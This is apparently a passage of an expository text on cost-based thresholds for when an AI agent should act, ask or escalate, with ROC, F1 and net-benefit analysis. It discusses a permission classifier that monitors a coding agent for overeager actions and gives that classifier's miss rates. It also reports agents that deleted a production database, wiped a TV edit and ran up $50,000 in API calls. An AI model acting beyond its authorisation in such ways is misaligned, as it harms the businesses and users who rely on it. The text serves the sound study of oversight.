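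Suppose the refund agent can ask the customer to confirm the order details, which costs $1 in delay and annoyance and halves the chance that the action is wrong. The expected cost of asking and then acting is $1 + (1 − *p*) × $30. Asking is the cheapest option when *p* is between 0.90 and 0.967. The agent should act at once above that range and escalate below it. At *p* = 0.933, where acting and escalating both have an expected cost of $4, asking first has an expected cost of $3.

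This assumes that the agent acts whatever the customer replies, but it can do better by choosing after it sees the reply. Say the agent is 90% sure that a refund is due for a damaged item. Acting would cost $6 on average, so it would normally escalate for $4. Instead it could ask for a photograph, again at a cost of $1. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the photograph is convincing and raises *p* to 0.99, and a 20% chance that it is unconvincing and lowers *p* to 0.54. The agent acts after a convincing photograph, at an expected cost of $0.60, and otherwise escalates for $4. The average is 0.8 × $0.60 + 0.2 × $4 = $1.28, which is $2.72 less than escalating immediately. After paying $1 for the question, the shop saves $1.72 on average.

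This saving, before subtracting the cost of asking, is the *value of information*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate it by imagining the possible replies to each question, revising their probabilities after each reply and averaging the results. The model asks the most valuable question if it is worth more than it costs, and otherwise acts. In one test, a model identified either an animal, worth 1 point, or a patient's disease, worth 10. With a cost of 0.01 per question, this method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best hand-tuned confidence cutoff, 0.90. Across four tasks and several question costs, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. Some of the gain probably comes from choosing better questions as well as allowing for the stakes, since the two methods differ in both respects.

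A question is worth nothing if every possible answer leads to the same decision, or if the answer would be the same whatever the facts, as with the confirmation that the airline agent sought before its wrongful $124 refund. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies this idea in Ask2Decide, a test in which an agent has to draw up a plan and an operator knows facts missing from the records. Software calculates each fact's value from the regret that can arise if the agent never learns it, so nobody has to judge whether a question was sensible.

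*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule under which the agent asks the user a question when the expected gain in information about the user's intent exceeds the cost of the exchange. Dong and colleagues object that rules based on information gain leave out the consequences of the final decision. For example, an agent could learn a great deal about why a customer disliked a $15 shirt without saving the shop anything.

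Looking something up often takes less effort than asking a person. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives a rule for a model that can search for evidence before answering a factual question. Each search multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor γ, which is less than 1. The model should search if γ times its accuracy after searching is at least its accuracy without searching. For example, if γ is 0.9 and a search raises accuracy from 80% to 95%, the model should search, because 0.9 × 95% is 85.5%. If its accuracy without searching were already 90%, it should not.

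### Reversible actions

The threshold also falls if mistakes become easier to correct. Horvitz shows that the probability needed for acting falls whenever an unwanted action does less harm, as when a needless appointment window covers less of the user's work on a larger screen. In the refund shop, an *undo window*, a period in which the shop can still reverse the agent's decision, could have the same effect. For example, the agent might approve a refund at once, while the payment goes out a day later.

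Suppose 80% of wrongful actions are discovered within the window and cost $5 each to reverse, while the remaining 20% still cost $60 each. The average cost of a wrongful action is then 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $60 = $16, and the threshold falls from 0.933 to 0.75. The cheapest of the shop's five settings also changes, from C to B. With the window, B costs $5,160 a month and C costs $6,700, down from $10,000 for C without it. If the shop added the window but left the agent at C, it would spend $1,540 a month more than at B.

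For a $2,000 mistake, the same window lowers the average cost to $404 but the threshold only to 0.990. Nearly all of that $404 comes from errors the shop doesn't catch within the window, so the share of errors it catches in time matters much more than the cost of reversing them.

Customers have a reason to complain when the agent wrongly refuses them, but not when it wrongly pays them. A window for catching errors would therefore probably work better for refusals than for payments, and the two should have different thresholds. If the shop instead had a person check every pending payment, it would again be paying to review each one.

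The delay can also have a cost when the agent is right. If waiting a day for the money costs the shop $0.50 per customer in goodwill, both entries for acting in the cost matrix rise by $0.50, to $0.50 when the agent is right and $16.50 when it is wrong. Escalating then saves $12.50 on a wrong proposal and wastes $3.50 on a right one, so the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.78.

An agent can also take a reversible step instead of acting fully or escalating. If it is unsure whether to delete a file, it can move the file to a folder that empties after a week. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the system is uncertain, partly because undoing a mistake can take a lot of work.

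### What the rule assumes

The calculation assumes that the agent's probabilities are correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises expected cost, and that larger biases raise it more. If an agent's confidence is always 0.05 too high, a threshold of 0.933 works like one of 0.883. The agent then acts on a $60 request with a true *p* of 0.90, at an expected cost of $6 instead of $4. With $2,000 at stake, the same bias leads it to act at a true *p* of 0.95, at an expected cost of $100 instead of $4. Language models' confidence is often biased, and the size and direction of the bias differ between models.

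*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. The refund agent would then have one threshold for proposals to pay and another for proposals to refuse. Ling and Sheng suggest a simpler remedy: try different cutoffs on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This only requires the agent to be right more often on the cases it is surer of. When the stakes vary, though, the agent may have to apply a threshold of 0.733 to one request and 0.998 to the next, so its probabilities must be accurate at both levels.

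The costs are also estimates. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, announced a paper with B. Zadrozny about problems where both costs and probabilities differ between cases and are unknown in advance. Uncertainty about *W* does not by itself change the rule, because the agent can use the average *W*. A mistake that is equally likely to cost $20 or $100 has the same threshold as one that always costs $60. But the agent must average over the cases it gets wrong. If dishonest customers tend to ask for larger refunds, the average refund understates what a wrongful payment costs, and the threshold comes out too low.

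Some organisations cannot put a price on a review, for instance because errors harm patients while reviews take up staff time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, study two alternatives. The first caps the average loss on the cases the system decides and has it decide as many as possible. The second fixes the share of cases it must decide and minimises the loss on them. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a threshold on the expected loss of each case, so a cap still implies a price for a review. If the refund shop allowed errors in at most 1% of the requests its agent settles, C would be the least cautious of the five settings that meets the limit. C is the cheapest choice only if a wrongful action costs between about 7 and 44 times as much as an escalation.

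The rule also treats each case separately, which fails when one answer would settle many cases. Suppose the agent is 95% sure how to read a new clause in the returns policy, and 200 requests depend on it. Since 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.933, the agent would act on all 200, at an expected cost of $600. Escalating one request and applying the reviewer's reading to the rest would cost $4.

When reviewers are busy, escalating one case for a $4 review can also leave no time to review another. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) covers this limit on how many cases people can process and traces the problem back to Chow's 1957 paper. When the queue is full, the agent should escalate the requests with the highest expected cost of acting, which are not always the ones it is least sure of. A $60 request at 90% confidence has an expected cost of $6, while a $2,000 request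 at 98% confidence has an expected cost of $40, so the second should go first. The effective cost of a review rises above $4 until the number of escalations matches what the staff can handle.

Minimising expected cost assumes that the decision-maker is risk-neutral. In the returns-policy example, the rule treats a 5% chance of losing $12,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $600. A shop that could not afford to lose $12,000 would need a higher threshold for acting or a fixed limit on what the agent may do alone.

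## Choosing an operating point on the precision–recall and ROC curves

The threshold formula is only as reliable as the agent's confidence figures. A shop that doubts those figures can try several thresholds on past requests, as Ling and Sheng suggest, and count both kinds of error at each one. Plotting the results shows which combinations of error rates the agent can reach, and the shop can then choose among them based on the cost of each kind of error.

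### How moving the threshold traces a curve

As the shop raises the threshold from zero, requests move to reviewers in order of the agent's confidence, least confident first, until reviewers see everything. Each request that moves raises escalation recall if the agent would have got it wrong. Otherwise it raises the *rate of unnecessary escalation*, which is the share of the agent's would-be correct cases that it escalates.

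A plot of recall against this rate is a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett, 2001) describes ROC analysis as a classic method from signal detection theory that is common in medical diagnosis. The refund agent's five settings give these points.

| Setting | Rate of unnecessary escalation | Escalation recall | Slope from the previous setting | Escalation precision |
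|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | – | undefined |
| B | 2% | 60% | 30 | 61% |
| C | 10% | 85% | 3.1 | 31% |
| D | 35% | 96% | 0.44 | 13% |
| E | 100% | 100% | 0.06 | 5% |

The curve runs from A in the bottom left corner to E in the top right. A perfect setting would sit in the top left corner, where the agent would escalate every error and nothing else. If the agent's confidence were unrelated to its errors, the curve would be the diagonal, and escalating 10% of the cases it got right would catch only 10% of the cases it got wrong. At C, the refund agent catches 85% of the cases it got wrong.

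The rate of unnecessary escalation is easily confused with the share of reviewers' work that is unnecessary. At C, reviewers receive 950 requests that the agent would have got right. These make up 10% of the 9,500 requests the agent would have got right, but 69% of the 1,375 requests that reach reviewers.

The precision–recall curve uses the last column instead, plotting precision against recall for the same settings as the ROC curve. According to *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015), when one system's ROC curve is better than another's throughout, its precision–recall curve is too. The precision–recall curve is more useful for managing the reviewers, because precision describes their queue.

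A straight line between two points on the precision–recall curve can give the wrong precision for a mix of them. If the shop ran half its requests at B and half at C, recall would be 72.5%, halfway between the two. Precision would be 39%, below the halfway figure of 46%, because C contributes far more escalations than B. On the ROC curve, both coordinates would fall halfway.

Precision at the left end of the precision–recall curve can also take any value from 0 to 1, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows. Precision there is the share of errors among the few cases the agent is least sure of. If the agent's answers in those cases are mostly right, most of its first few escalations would be unnecessary.

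### The slope of an equal-cost line

To find the cheapest point on the ROC curve, the shop needs to know how much extra recall justifies a given amount of extra review. Moving one percentage point to the right on the plot sends reviewers another 95 requests that the agent got right, which costs 95 × $4 = $380. Moving one point up catches another 5 errors, which saves 5 × $56 = $280 after the cost of reviewing them. The shop therefore breaks even if each point to the right brings 380 / 280 ≈ 1.36 points of recall.

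The same calculation works for any costs. With π for the base rate, and *W* and *E* as in the threshold formula, two settings have the same expected cost when

(rise in recall) / (rise in unnecessary escalation) = *E* × (1 − π) / ((*W* − *E*) × π).

Provost and Fawcett derive this slope for classifiers in general. All points on a line with this slope have the same expected cost, and lines closer to the top left have a lower expected cost. The setting with the lowest expected cost is where a line of slope 1.36, moved down from the top left corner, first touches the curve.

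For the refund agent, the line first touches the curve at C. The step from B to C has a slope of 3.1, which is more than enough added recall to justify the extra reviews. The step from C to D has a slope of 0.44, which is not enough. C also has the lowest monthly total, at $10,000.

### Settings that are never the cheapest

The slopes in the table fall at every step, so the curve bends the same way throughout and each of the five settings is cheapest for some cost of a wrongful action. Measured curves are often less regular. If the shop tried a sixth setting, X, that escalated 65% of the errors and 5% of the right cases, it would catch more errors than B and make fewer unnecessary escalations than C. X would still never be the cheapest setting, because it lies below the straight line from B to C, which has a recall of 69% at that point. If a wrongful action costs about $28, B and C both cost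 $7,624 a month and X costs $8,156. C is cheaper than X at higher costs, and B is cheaper than X at lower ones.

The *convex hull* of the points is the outline a string would make if pulled tight over them from above. Provost and Fawcett prove that some point on the hull always has the lowest expected cost, whatever the error costs and the base rate. A team comparing many settings can therefore discard any below the hull before agreeing on the error costs.

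They also show how to reach points on the hull between two settings, by choosing at random which setting handles each case. If the shop ran 37.5% of its requests at C and the rest at B, it would make as many unnecessary escalations as X but catch about 347 errors instead of 325. This helps when reviewers can handle only a fixed number of cases. With room for 1,000 reviews a month, the shop could run about 58% of requests at C and the rest at B, and catch about 372 errors. If the agent gives a fine-grained confidence score, the shop can choose a threshold in between and doesn't need random mixing. Mixing is more useful when the setting is a sentence in the agent's instructions and only a few wordings exist. The drawback is that two customers with identical requests may get different treatment by chance.

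Provost and Fawcett draw one hull over several classifiers, which works because the classifiers all have the same positives, such as fraudulent accounts. It does not work for comparing agents, because a positive here is a case that the agent itself would get wrong, so a better agent has fewer of them. Suppose a second agent would get only 200 requests wrong instead of 500, and at one setting it escalates 70% of these and 10% of the rest. This setting is well below C on the ROC plot, but it leaves only 60 wrongful actions and needs 1,120 reviews, for a total of $8,080 a month against $10,000. Agents should therefore be compared on total cost, though the ROC curve is still good for choosing a setting for one agent.

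### A band of costs is enough

C was the cheapest setting for every cost ratio between 10 and 30, so an approver needs only a rough price for a wrongful action to choose it. Each of the other settings is also cheapest over its own range of prices. If reviews cost $4 each, each setting's monthly cost is a fixed sum plus the number of remaining wrongful actions times their price, *W*.

| Setting | Monthly cost | Cheapest when a wrongful action costs |
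|---|---|---|
| A | 500 × *W* | less than about $7 |
| B | $1,960 + 200 × *W* | about $7 to $28 |
| C | $5,500 + 75 × *W* | about $28 to $177 |
| D | $15,220 + 20 × *W* | about $177 to $1,240 |
| E | $40,000 | more than about $1,240 |

Each boundary is the cost per wrongful action at which two neighbouring settings have the same total cost. For example, moving from B to C adds $3,540 in review costs and prevents 125 wrongful actions, so it saves money when a wrongful action costs more than $28.32.

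On a graph of cost against *W*, each setting is a straight line, and the best setting at any *W* is the one whose line is lowest. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Technical Note*, describe how, in general, a point on the ROC plot becomes a line on a cost plot and the convex hull becomes the lower edge of all the lines. The line for a setting below the hull, such as X, is never the lowest.

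Provost and Fawcett give an example in which a range of costs is enough to choose a classifier. Negatives outnumber positives by 5 to 1, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a missed case costs $200 to $250. The equal-cost slope then lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and the same classifier is best throughout that range. Over a wider range of slopes, from 0.5 to 3, each of three classifiers is best for part of the range.

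A more precise estimate is worth the effort when the plausible range includes a boundary between operating points. If the cost could be anywhere from $100 to $300, the choice is between C and D. At $100, C costs $13,000 a month and D costs $17,220. At $300, C costs $28,000 and D costs $21,220. The wrong choice could cost the shop $4,220 a month at the low end or $6,780 at the high end.

The boundaries also move with the price of a review. If a review cost $8, every boundary would double, and C would be cheapest from about $57, so a wrongful action costing $60 would be only just inside C's band. The highest boundary is the least certain because it depends on only 20 errors that the agent fails to escalate at D. Ten more such errors in the test would lower it by about a third.

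### Why precision moves with the base rate

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives a formula for precision in terms of the two rates on the ROC plot. In the terms used here, it is

precision = recall / (recall + rate of unnecessary escalation × (1 − π) / π).

At C, precision is 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.10 × 19) = 31%. Precision depends on how common errors are, unlike recall and the rate of unnecessary escalation, which are each calculated from only one kind of case. The table shows what happens if the mix of easy and difficult requests changes but the agent treats each kind as before.

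| Base rate | Precision at B | Precision at C | Precision at D | Equal-cost slope | Cheapest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 8% | 3% | 7.1 | B |
| 5% | 61% | 31% | 13% | 1.36 | C |
| 20% | 88% | 68% | 41% | 0.29 | D |

Williams tested the formula on a simulated problem. He measured a classifier's precision–recall curve on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then used the formula to predict the curve for a test with 500 positives. The predicted curve agreed well with the measured one.

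The ROC curve is the same in all three rows, but the lowest-cost point on it changes. The threshold formula contains no base rate because it assumes calibrated confidence, and a change in the mix of cases undoes that calibration. If the base rate rose from 5% to 20% in this way, the agent would be right only 80% of the time on requests where it had been right 95% of the time. If it still reported 95% confidence, it would act on those requests when it should escalate.

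Because precision depends on the base rate, published precision figures are hard to apply to another business. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that talks to customers about fraud, scams and disputed payments and sends them to the right team. A separate component decides when to move the conversation to another channel, such as a phone line to specialists, if, for example, the customer seems vulnerable. The paper reports the precision and recall of these handoffs, both above 90%, separately from the agent's overall accuracy. This is good practice because readers can see that the component rarely misses a handoff and rarely makes a needless one. The positives are conversations that call for a handoff under the bank's rules, which is a narrower set than the cases the agent would get wrong.

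However, Atreya and colleagues do not give the share of test conversations that called for a handoff. If it was half, precision and recall of 90% imply that the component handed over 10% of the conversations it should have kept. In live traffic where only 5% of customers needed a handoff, the same component would have a precision of 32%, so about two of every three handoffs would be unnecessary. If only 5% of the test conversations called for a handoff, the component wrongly handed over about 0.5% of the others, and its precision in that live traffic would still be 90%.

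### What F1 assumes about costs

People who want a single number often choose the setting with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For an escalating agent, it works out as

F1 = 2 × (errors escalated) / (all errors + all escalations).

Escalating another batch of cases raises F1 if the share of errors in the batch is more than half the current F1. At B, F1 is 0.61, so the next batch must contain more than about 30% errors to raise it. The batch between B and C contains 14%, so escalating it lowers F1. Given the shop's costs, though, any batch with more than 6.7% errors is worth reviewing, including this one.

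A 30% cutoff would be right for a business in which a wrongful action costs 3.3 times as much as an escalation. Nobody chose that ratio, and it changes with the agent's performance. At an F1 of 0.9 the implied ratio is 2.2, and at an F1 of 0.3 it is 6.7. As an agent gets better at spotting its own errors, F1 therefore penalises the errors it misses less, although they cost the business as much as before.

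A variant called F2 gives recall more weight. For the refund agent, F2 is highest at C, with 0.63 against 0.60 at B. C is also the cheapest setting when a wrongful action costs $60. If a wrongful action cost $300, D would be cheaper, but F2 would still be highest at C because the formula does not include that cost.

Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, illustrate the danger of choosing a classifier by F1 or accuracy with an invented factory that sorts electronic components into two types. Putting a short-lived component into a device that needs a long-lived one costs 335 units of money, while the opposite mistake costs 35. A classifier with an F1 of 0.77 and an accuracy of 75% loses 3.5 units per component, while one with an F1 of 0.59 and an accuracy of 62% earns 3.5.

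Dyrland and colleagues show that a measure can rank every pair of classifiers correctly for some business only if it is equivalent to giving each of the four outcomes a fixed value and adding up the results. Accuracy meets this condition, but precision, F1 and the area under the ROC curve do not, so they rank some pairs wrongly whatever the costs are. Dyrland and colleagues also find that rough cost estimates, with errors as large as 20% of the largest value, still rank more pairs correctly than these measures do. This offers some reassurance to an approver who hesitates to assign an uncertain cost to a wrongful action.

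The area under the ROC curve is the probability that the agent is less confident in a randomly chosen wrong case than in a randomly chosen right one. For the refund agent it is about 0.93. But 93% of that area lies to the right of C, where the agent escalates more than a tenth of the requests it would get right, and most of those settings would be too expensive for the shop. Flores and colleagues, following the statistician David Hand, explain that the area amounts to an average of regret over many cost ratios, with weights that depend on the classifier's own scores. They consider it suitable for one kind of problem, in which there is a fixed quota of cases to act on but its size is not yet known.

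Medical researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 performance measures against two criteria, and F1 is the only one that meets neither. It recommends reporting the area under the ROC curve together with a calibration plot, the distribution of predicted probabilities, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit.

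### Net benefit

*Net benefit* includes the cost ratio in the measure. Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* for medical prediction models, because measures of accuracy ignored clinical consequences and a full decision analysis often required extra data. They start from the *threshold probability*, the risk of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, which reflects how the patient weighs a missed disease against a needless treatment.

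Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of a prostate biopsy. A doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold probability of 10%. The odds at that probability are 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For the refund agent, the threshold probability is the chance of error above which it should escalate. At a cost of $60 this is 1 in 15, with odds of 1 to 14. Net benefit is then

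recall × π − (rate of unnecessary escalation) × (1 − π) × *w*,

where *w* is the odds at the threshold probability. At setting C, out of 10,000 requests, the agent catches 425 errors and makes 950 unnecessary escalations, 14 of which cancel out one caught error. The net benefit is 425 − 950 / 14, or about 357 errors. In other words, C is worth as much to the shop as a setting that caught 357 errors and never bothered a reviewer needlessly.

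| Setting | Net benefit at *W* = $20 (threshold probability 20%) | At *W* = $60 (6.7%) | At *W* = $200 (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 253 | 286 | 296 |
| C | 188 | 357 | 406 |
| D | −351 | 243 | 412 |
| E | −1,875 | −179 | 306 |

The best setting in each column is the one the cost bands gave. Plotting net benefit against the threshold probability gives a *decision curve*, which always includes the two default policies of treating everybody and treating nobody. For the shop, these are setting E, which escalates everything, and setting A, which never asks. E is worse than A at $60 but much better at $200. Vickers and colleagues would recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across the range of preferences doctors and patients could reasonably hold. They stop the biopsy plot at 20% because they think nobody should demand a higher risk than that before agreeing to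 a biopsy.

At a given cost ratio, the setting with the highest net benefit is always the one with the lowest regret. Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit equals the base rate minus regret/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the cost proportion. They prefer regret for averaging over a range of costs, since the usual form of net benefit is poorly suited to it.

Net benefit counts errors caught, and a better agent has fewer errors to catch, so net benefit has the same flaw as the ROC plot for comparing agents. Vickers and colleagues describe a second version that solves this problem by counting the interventions avoided compared with treating everybody. For the shop, these are the reviews avoided compared with escalating everything. At C, the agent correctly settles 8,550 requests alone and gets 75 wrong. Each wrong one cancels out 14 avoided reviews, which leaves 7,500 reviews avoided. The second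 agent in the earlier comparison, with its 60 wrongful actions, avoids 7,980, so it does better on this measure, as it does on total cost.

A decision curve also shows poor calibration, which an ROC curve does not. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a cancer model's predicted risks by 10. The patients would still be ranked in the same order, so the ROC curve would not change, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and might decline a biopsy. Similarly, an overconfident agent could have an excellent ROC curve and still act far too often.

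### A permission classifier for a coding agent

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) gives error rates for two settings of a deployed system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a classifier built on another model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Blocking a harmless action corresponds to an unnecessary escalation, and letting a dangerous action through corresponds to a wrongful action.

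The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information at greater length and can overrule it. Anthropic measured wrongful blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The table adds the resulting counts per million actions, assuming for illustration that 1 in 1,000 is dangerous.

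| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Wrongful blocks per million | Misses per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 84,915 | 66 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 3,996 | 170 |

The first stage alone prevents 104 more misses than the two stages together, but it causes 80,919 more wrongful blocks. It is therefore the better setting only if a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a wrongful block. Compared with having no classifier, the two stages together prevent 830 misses and cause 3,996 wrongful blocks, so they are worth using if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a wrongful block.

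The break-even figure depends heavily on the base rate. It would be about 77 wrongful blocks if 1 action in 100 were dangerous, and about 7,800 if 1 in 10,000 were. The base rate also affects what share of the blocks users see are correct. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, only 17% of the full classifier's blocks stop a dangerous action, even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. For the first stage alone, the share would be about 1%.

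The miss rates are much less certain than the block rates, because 17% of 52 is only nine actions. If the 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The two settings differ by five or six actions, which would put the break-even figure between roughly 370 and 1,700. The sample was also not random, because it came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so it left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the best expected result even when a difference is not statistically significant, and use the uncertainty to decide whether to gather more data. More data would clearly help here, and Anthropic says it will keep adding to the set.

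The system is designed to keep blocks inexpensive. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a wrongful block normally leads to one retry. If a retry cost 5 cents in computing and delay, 780 retries would cost $39. A single deleted database costs far more, so on these figures the cautious first stage seems better.

A wrongful block can cost more than a retry, because the agent stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If 8.5% of harmless actions were blocked, a session would on average reach 20 wrongful blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. The cautious setting would bring back many of the interruptions that auto mode is meant to remove. If an interruption cost $4 and every 20 blocks caused one, each block would cost 25 cents including the retry, and the break-even cost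 of a miss would rise to about $195. Missing some of these actions could still cost more than that, and Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier, and made it the default on several of its plans in August 2026 after a test in which it caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic also reports a 7% miss rate on deliberately difficult synthetic cases and warns against reading this as the miss rate on real traffic. An operating point holds only for the mix of cases it was measured on. When Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, they found a miss rate far above Anthropic's 17%.

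## Putting a price on a wrongful action

The refund shop's $60 for a wrongful action was an assumption. A real shop would have to estimate the figure, at least well enough to tell which setting's cost band it falls in. Estimation methods can give very different figures, often because they count different people's losses.

### Adding up the losses

The most direct method is to sample past wrongful actions, add up what each one cost in money paid out, staff time, lost customers and legal liability, and take the average as *W*. Each loss has to be measured against what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly, which can change *W* a great deal.

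In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 over a wrong answer from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot replied that passengers could apply up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The award consisted of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

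The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at full fare. If the chatbot had given the right answer and Moffatt had applied before flying, the airline would have received C$979.48 for the two flights, the same amount it kept after paying the damages. On that comparison, the error cost the airline C$161.14 plus the staff time spent on months of emails and a tribunal case. The error would have cost the whole C$812.02 only if Moffatt would otherwise have paid full fare.

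An estimate made soon after an error can also be too high. After the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026, the company's customers were missing reservation records and new sign-ups, and the founder was still trying to restore service 30 hours later. Anyone estimating the cost that day would have assumed the data was permanently lost. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway, the company hosting the database, later recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to more cases. Like the undo window in the refund shop, such a delay reduces the loss from the same mistake.

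When nobody can recover the work, the main cost is the time needed to redo it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, destroying months of editing.

Estimates based on past losses can also miss rare disasters. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. A financial company's accounting agent repeatedly tried to fix a corrupted record, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in charges, not counting the cost of the live transactions it disrupted.

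If one in 1,000 of the refund agent's wrongful actions cost $50,000, the average would rise by $50, raising *W* from $60 to about $110. A month with 500 wrongful actions would include no such case about 61% of the time, so a shop that looked at only one month would probably miss this cost. Churchill recommends a spending limit that stops the agent and passes the problem to a person. A limit of $1,000 would reduce the extra $50 to $1.

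### Wrongful approvals and wrongful denials

The $60 average combines two errors that cost the shop money in different ways. In a wrongful approval, the shop pays a refund it did not owe. A wrongful denial saves the shop a refund it did owe, but the shop then loses money on complaints and lost customers. Suppose the average refund is $40. After a wrongful denial, half of the customers complain, and each complaint costs the shop the $40 refund plus $30 in staff time. A quarter of the customers stop buying, and the shop loses $380 in future profit from each.

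| Average cost to the shop | Wrongful approval | Wrongful denial |
|---|---|---|
| Refund at the time of the decision | $40 | −$40 |
| Complaints | $0 | $35 |
| Lost customers | $0 | $95 |
| Total | $40 | $90 |

If 300 of the agent's 500 would-be errors are wrongful approvals and 200 are wrongful denials, the average error costs $60. But paying needs a confidence threshold of 0.90 and refusing needs 0.956. An agent that is 93% sure should pay the refund if it thinks the customer is owed one, and escalate if it thinks the customer is not. A single threshold of 0.933, based on the average cost, would escalate both cases.

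Lost customers are the hardest item to measure, because people who leave seldom explain why. If a shop left them out, it would put the cost of a wrongful denial at −$5. Refusing a valid claim would then appear to earn $5 more than paying it, and an agent that minimised this cost would refuse every request.

### Who bears the cost

The shop's table also omits customers' losses. Half of the customers the shop wrongly refuses never get their $40, an average loss of $20 per wrongful denial. If the other half each spend an hour complaining, valued at $20, the average loss rises by $10. Including these losses, a wrongful denial costs $120, and the threshold for denial rises to 0.967.

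Liability makes the operator bear some of these losses, but only for people who pursue a claim. If one in 20 passengers misled like Moffatt went to the tribunal and the rest gave up, Air Canada would gain an average of about C$610 per misled passenger, compared with giving all of them the reduced fare. At PocketOS, much of the harm fell on the car-rental firms that used its software. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of them "literally cannot operate their businesses without us".

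Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how much an operator's accounts can leave out. It used simple automation, not an AI agent. Software spread each person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government demanded repayment unless the person could show that the figure was wrong.

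In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

While the scheme ran, the government counted each recovered debt as a saving and each staff check as an expense, which made more automation look worthwhile. The costs reached the budget only later, through refunds, A$112 million in compensation under the first settlement, and another A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in 2025. Even those payments do not measure the harm. An operator that can make people pay money they don't owe needs to count those people's losses from the start, because its own accounts will show most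 wrongful denials as gains.

### Official values for deaths and injuries

Some errors can injure or kill people. Governments put a value on preventing deaths when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The *value of a statistical life* is the amount that a group of people would together pay to reduce their risks by enough to prevent one death on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation currently uses this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it as prices and real incomes rise.

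The department's earlier memorandum, *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Trottenberg and Rivkin), also covers injuries, which the department values as fractions of a death. These range from 0.3% for a minor injury to 59.3% for a critical one, or about $43,000 to $8.4 million at the current value of a statistical life.

An operator multiplies these figures by the chance that a wrongful action leads to the harm. Suppose a pharmacy's phone agent sometimes processes a routine refill for a caller who needs urgent care, and one in 10,000 of these errors leads to a death. Each error then has an expected cost of $1,420. If a nurse's review costs $40, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2.8%.

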